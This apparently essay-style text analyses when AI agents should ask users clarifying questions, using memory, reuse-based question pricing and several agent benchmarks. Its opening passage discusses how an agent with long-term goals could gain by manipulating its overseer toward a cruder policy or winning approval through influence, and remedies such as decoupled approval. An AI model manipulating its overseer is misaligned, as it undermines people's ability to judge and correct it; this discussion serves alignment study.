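An agent that cares about future answers may have a reason to influence them. Suppose the shop's agent wants to reduce its losses over the next thousand refunds. If it persuaded the overseer to adopt a cruder policy, it could predict the overseer's decisions more easily, even if customers were worse off. A short-sighted agent would gain nothing from this, because the benefit comes only with later refunds. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay, similarly argues that an agent that imitates a human and gives future time steps no weight wouldn't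 give the human a simple plan just to make the human easier to imitate later.

One reply is to let the asking rule look ahead while keeping the agent's goal short-term. In the recursion, the agent would use the value of later decisions only to choose between asking and acting. When acting, it would pick the action with the best immediate payoff, V(b). Similarly, in BoMAI, expected learning affects when the mentor takes over, but the agent seeks reward only within the episode. A weighted coin or a familiarity test also makes the agent ask without giving it a goal that depends on later answers.

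This division is harder to maintain when the agent chooses its own questions. For example, "Shall I approve every refund under £20?" could settle many future cases, so a rule based on long-run value might favour it. But the overseer might accept the suggestion without considering exceptions that an open question would have brought up. A designer can reduce this risk by using the long-run calculation only to decide when to ask, and separately choosing the wording most likely to get an accurate answer.

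The agent's training matters too. The formulas for long-run value treat the overseer's wishes as fixed, so an agent gains nothing under them by changing those wishes. But training on results measured over a long period would reward anything that reduced later losses, including changing what the overseer wants. The essay also warns that training an agent on short-term rewards doesn't guarantee that it will reason in a short-sighted way.

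Even an agent with a truly short-term goal has some reason to influence its overseer, because it could manipulate them now to win approval now. One proposed remedy, decoupled approval, has the overseer judge an action from a state of mind that the action hasn't affected. The essay gives the example of an agent planning to write a novel containing propaganda in favour of AI. Reading the novel may influence the overseer's judgement, but without reading it they will find it harder to predict the novel's effects.

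## Language-model agents that remember what users tell them

An overseer's answer can help with later decisions only if the agent still has it. If a language model starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones, its horizon ends with the conversation, even if the overseer uses the model for years. An agent with memory may still fail to save an answer, find it again or act on it.

Suppose the shop's agent handles one refund per session for 100 sessions. As before, a question costs 2 and knowing the policy saves 1 per refund. The agent asks once, in the first session, and might lose the answer in any of the gaps between sessions:

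| Chance of keeping the answer through each gap | Expected saving from the answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 63 |
| 100% | 100 |

Unreliable memory therefore has the same effect as a discount factor. If the chance of keeping the answer across each gap is below about 50%, the question isn't worth asking, and even a 1% chance of loss at each gap removes more than a third of the benefit. An agent can also keep the answer but fail to act on it. Wang and colleagues cite two benchmarks in which models often failed to follow preferences that users had already expressed.

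### Pricing a question by the tasks it will affect

Wang and colleagues designed an asking rule for agents with a working memory. Their method, Active Preference Acquisition (APA), is the one that acquired 80.3% of the preferences whose value depended on reuse. The agent writes each answer to a permanent profile that it can use in every later task. It has a chance to ask before the first task and again whenever a task arrives. Each time, it works as follows:

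1. A language model looks at the user's history and picks up to ten unknown preferences to consider from a fixed catalogue.
2. The model estimates how often each of 16 kinds of task, such as flights or meetings, will come up among the tasks that remain.
3. For each preference, the program takes three sample tasks of each kind. It works out which option the agent would choose without the preference and which it would choose after each possible answer, and averages the improvement.
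4. The program adds up the expected improvement over the remaining tasks. It then subtracts the query cost and a penalty for having the user disclose something private.
5. The agent asks the question with the highest net value per unit of query cost, updates the profile and recalculates. It stops when no question has a positive net value or when it has used up its budget for that interaction.

In symbols, the expected improvement from learning preference m is

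V(m) = Σ n_f · R(m, f) · I(m, f)

where the sum runs over the kinds of task f. Here n_f is the expected number of future tasks of that kind, R is the share of sample tasks in which the preference matters, and I is the average improvement in those tasks.

For example, suppose 12 tasks remain and the model predicts that a quarter of them, or three, will be flights. If a seat preference matters in two of the three sample flights, and knowing it raises the score by 0.06 in each of those two, the answer is worth 3 × 2/3 × 0.06 = 0.12. The agent should ask if the total cost is below 0.12.

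Like the formula for the value of probing, this formula multiplies an average gain by a number of future decisions. It counts each kind of task separately, so future restaurant bookings don't add to the value of learning a seat preference. It omits the benefit to the current task, but including that benefit made no consistent difference to the results. Among the 120 users with reuse-dependent preferences, APA already acquired 241 of the 242 preferences that were worth acquiring for a single task alone.

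### Measuring the value of an unasked question

Researchers can't tell from usage logs what an agent lost by not asking, because nobody knows how the answer would have changed its choices. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the users and the tasks. Each task is a choice among made-up options, such as flights with different seats, layovers and prices. An option scores 0 if it breaks one of the user's firm requirements. Otherwise it scores between 0.2 and 1, depending on its general quality and how well it suits the user. Because the researchers know each user's full profile and the agent chooses by a fixed procedure, they can rerun a task with one preference added to what the agent knows and measure exactly how much the score changes.

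They compared APA with other policies on 180 users with ten tasks each, using a small open model, Qwen3-8B. The net result is the total task score minus query costs and disclosure penalties:

| Policy | Questions per user | Task score | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Ask about everything | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
| Ask what a language model ranks as most worth knowing | 11.3 | 7.08 | 5.63 |
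| Value each question by the current task only | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| Ask at random, spending no more than APA | 3.7 | 6.59 | 6.23 |
| Ask what affects any one kind of task most, spending no more than APA | 3.7 | 7.04 | 6.68 |
| APA | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| Ideal schedule | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

The current-task rule achieved 49% of the ideal schedule's gain over never asking, and APA achieved 61%. The difference between them, 0.09, could be due to chance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.06). Letting a language model rank the questions by importance did worse than never asking. Under that policy, the agent learned every unknown detail that the researchers had included as a distraction, such as the user's favourite colour.

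### More questions, earlier questions or better ones

APA asked nearly twice as many questions as the current-task rule, but the number alone doesn't explain its lead, since random questions under the same budget left users slightly worse off than no questions. A rule that asked about whatever most affected any one kind of task came within 0.07 of APA without estimating how often those tasks would come up. That rule also treats query costs differently, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much counting reuse adds.

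Predicting which tasks would come up didn't measurably help. When the researchers replaced the model's forecast with equal weights for all 16 kinds of task, the net result was still 6.76. When they told the agent what the next task would be and had it value only that task, the result fell to 6.68, although chance could explain the drop. The benchmark's tasks are fairly regular, which may make a forecast less useful than it would be for a real user. But if the result holds elsewhere, an agent could get most of the benefit by assuming that many varied tasks lie ahead.

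The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of asking earlier. APA could ask before the first task, while the current-task rule could ask only once a task arrived. Over 20 tasks, APA learned 92 of the 198 reuse-dependent preferences before the first task that used them, although the ideal schedule never required this. In a few cases, the ideal schedule placed questions about other preferences early to stay within the budget for each interaction. For example, one restaurant booking depended on both how far the user would travel and how much they would spend. Asking about both at once would have exceeded the budget, so the schedule placed the distance question one task earlier. Wang and colleagues attribute APA's advantage to counting reuse and don't claim that asking early helped.

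The choice of questions left more room for improvement. Within the ten tasks, 39% of APA's questions brought no benefit, compared with 31% for the current-task rule and 3% for the ideal schedule. The ideal schedule asked about as many questions as the current-task rule, but its net result was 0.39 higher. However, it used the hidden answers, so it could skip any question whose answer would change nothing. A real agent can't know in advance which questions those are, so two questions per user isn't a realistic target.

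The benefit of counting later tasks also depended on how many there were. The researchers repeated the comparison with shorter and longer series of tasks. They also generated 16,560 more users and selected the 60 with the most reuse-dependent preferences. APA's lead over the current-task rule was:

| Number of tasks | All 180 users | 60 selected users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
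| 5 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 1.30 |

For a user who would give the agent only five tasks, looking ahead made almost no difference. With 20 tasks, it helped the selected users considerably, but they were a favourable case. Among the 180 ordinary users, no single lead from looking ahead was statistically clear after correction, although the lead's growth from one task to 20 was.

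### How far ahead training looks

APA calculates the value of each question while the agent is running. Training can instead give a model a general tendency to ask, and the strength of that tendency depends on the time horizon used in training.

Developers commonly train chat models on ratings of one reply at a time. A rater who sees only the next reply may prefer a complete answer based on a guess over a clarifying question. Such training is even more short-sighted than the one-step rule, which counts the value of the user's answer to the present decision.

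Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, extended the judgement of a response to include the next exchange. For example, a question about "football" could refer to either of two sports. The model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Simulated users with different interpretations reply to each clarifying question, and the model then answers each user. Training favours the response that gives the most users the answer they expected, or the direct answer if there is a tie.

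This training improved the answers of three small models by 4 to 6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with training on ratings of single replies. These models asked a question every time. Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could choose between asking and answering. Before learning from simulated exchanges, the one built on Llama 2 responded to about 12% of requests with a question. Afterwards it did so for about 56%, and its score rose from 21.3 to 24.3.

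Some of the measured benefit of asking may come from how the user was simulated. On questions with only one interpretation, the Llama 3 model scored 43 when it always asked first, compared with 31 for a version that answered directly. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that clarifying questions help a model find the right answer even when a request is clear. But GPT-4, which simulated the user, had seen the expected answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, though others may still have included hints.

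*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) looks further ahead within the conversation. For each possible reply, the method simulates the next few turns with a language model playing the user. It then scores the whole conversation on how well the user's task turned out, how much the user had to read and write, and how engaging another model judged the exchange to be. Training favours replies that lead to higher scores. In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. Code that made several unrequested assumptions was rated higher when only the immediate reply was judged, but asking about those assumptions first scored higher once the simulated turns were included.

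Wu and colleagues compared the trained model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, with the original and with a version prompted to ask questions:

| Task and measure | Original model | Prompted to ask | Trained on later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing documents, similarity to the intended text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Writing code, share that passed tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics, share correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

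Looking two or three turns ahead generally worked better than looking one turn ahead or judging only the immediate reply. The training also made the model ask more unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but also on about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

Wu and colleagues also tested the model with 201 people, who each wrote a document with one of the three versions. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. People took longer with the version prompted to ask than with the original, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same questions. The trained model also sometimes asked people for information they had already given.

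Both training methods stop counting benefits at or before the end of the conversation. If a question would help only with next month's request, Zhang and colleagues' method favours a direct answer, because asking and answering directly tie on the present request. Wu and colleagues' method lowers the question's score for the extra reading and writing but doesn't count the later benefit. A model trained either way could therefore ask too little about lasting preferences, even with perfect memory.

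### Twenty sessions with the same user

In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) measured the value of memory over a longer period. They simulated 100 users, each with three preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as giving short replies or offering several options. Each user worked through 20 problems in each of five subjects, one problem per session. When the agent ignored a preference, the user objected and made no progress on the problem in that turn.

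After each session, the agent writes notes on what it has learned about the user. It reads all the notes at the start of the next session and retrieves relevant parts as the conversation goes on. With the Llama-3.3-70B model, memory had the following average effects:

| Measure | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 41.8% | 46.4% |
| Objections per session | 2.98 | 1.96 |
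| Messages per session | 16.0 | 14.5 |

The reductions in objections and messages grew fastest over the first five sessions and levelled off over the last ten. This fits the argument that information about a user is most useful early, but the agent got most of that information from objections. When Mehri and colleagues gave an agent the user's preferences from the start, it did only about as well as the agent with memory. Asking for all three preferences in the first session would therefore probably have helped little. But these users objected whenever the agent broke a preference, while real users may let many small annoyances pass.

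The benefit of memory depended heavily on the quality of the notes. With the small model Qwen-2.5-7B, adding memory reduced the share of problems solved by 1.0 point. After Mehri and colleagues trained the model to write notes covering every preference the user had insisted on, memory raised the share by 3.4 points. This training rewards the agent for recording what users reveal, but not for asking questions that help in later sessions, so it keeps the short horizon of the other training methods.

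In a small study with 19 people, memory also shortened conversations. The median conversation started at 8 turns both with and without memory, but by the third coding session it was 6 turns with memory and 10 without. However, the participants were acting out preferences the researchers had given them. They found memory less helpful when the sessions covered different kinds of work, and they found remembered preferences less effective than ones they restated. An agent that assumes every answer carries over in full will therefore overestimate the value of asking.

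### What a long history leaves unresolved

An agent with a long record of its user has fewer reasons to ask, but it still has to recognise what the record doesn't cover. Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *iPrefBench* with 130 vague requests on a simulated iphone with 26 apps. The agent could read a history of 3,051 events and ask a simulated user questions. It could infer some of the missing details from the history, but only the user could supply the rest. For example, if the user asks for a table at their usual restaurant tomorrow, the agent can infer the restaurant from the history but has to ask about the time and the number of guests.

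Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven models tested, carried out 92% of the required actions but got everything right in only 48% of tasks. It obtained 44% of the details that only the user could supply, while the other models obtained 11% to 26%. Tasks had an average of 0.89 such details, but no model sent more than 0.35 messages with questions per task.

Ning and colleagues then varied how much of the history the agent could see. With Qwen3.8-27B, the 50 most relevant events raised accuracy on inferable details from 35% to 63%, and the full history brought no further gain. With more history, the model asked fewer questions, and a larger share of them were necessary. But it also stopped asking some questions it still needed to ask, so the share of user-only details it obtained by asking fell from 34% with no history to 21% with the full history.

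This failure often occurred because the agents didn't treat the missing detail as uncertain. One agent had to book a trip without knowing the dates, and accepted the dates that the app had filled in. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking, then justified a guess instead. Counting later decisions can't correct this kind of overconfidence. A short horizon has little to do with the failure, because the number of guests at tomorrow's dinner usually has no bearing on later dinners, so the one-step rule would value the question correctly.

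Telling agents to look for gaps before starting work made a large difference:

| Model and instructions | Messages with questions per task | User-only details obtained | Requests that were necessary | Tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, may ask at any time | 0.24 | 25.7% | 60.4% | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, looks for gaps first | 1.37 | 85.0% | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, may ask at any time | 0.21 | 21.2% | 70.6% | 26.2% |
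| Qwen3.8-27B, looks for gaps first | 0.84 | 69.0% | 60.9% | 35.4% |

For Claude Sonnet 5, the extra questions raised the share of fully correct tasks by almost 15 percentage points, but more than half of its questions were now unnecessary. Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for each question, which the benchmark doesn't set.

A user's history can also mislead the agents, which made more mistakes about the user's wishes when a request contradicted old habits or when recent behaviour had changed. They asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable, so they asked more readily when they met a visible obstacle than when they had to notice a gap themselves.

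### What real usage shows about early questions

Programs played the user in most of these experiments. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the program either gave the exact value of the preference or refused to answer. Real people give vague answers, change their minds and get annoyed in ways that a fixed penalty per question doesn't capture. They might also object to a question unrelated to their request, such as one about plane seats while booking a hotel. Such objections matter most for an agent that asks early, because many of its questions concern tasks the user hasn't brought up yet. The studies with real people covered one conversation or three consecutive sessions, which is too short to show whether early questions are worthwhile over weeks.

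Data from deployed agents cover longer periods but measure other things. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a study by Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, drew on millions of interactions. As users gained experience, the share of sessions in which they let the agent act without approving each step rose from about 20% to over 40%. They also interrupted it more often, with interruptions rising from 5% to about 9% of turns. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to a summary of the findings posted by CFA UK, a British association of investment professionals. These figures don't show whether the agent asks too little in a user's first weeks, or even whether it asks less then than it does later.

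Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people. It compares users by how well they understand the task, which is different from how long they have worked with the agent. An expert's prompt typically led to 12 actions and a novice's to about five. The sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it is poorly suited to following individual users over time.

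None of these studies tests the claim that short-sighted rules ask too little early in deployment. A direct test would give each new user one of two agents with the same memory. One agent would value each question only by the current task, and the other would also count later tasks. Researchers would then compare questions, mistakes and corrections week by week. The two-week office study by Kapoor and Horvitz came closest because it followed real users from the start, but it didn't include a one-step rule.

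Existing logs could support a weaker test. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) collects 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 projects, or about 13 per project. Researchers could put each project's sessions in order and compare how often the agent asked questions in the first few sessions and in later ones. That would show whether agents ask less at the start. To judge whether they ask too little, researchers would also have to estimate what the answers to unasked questions would have changed.
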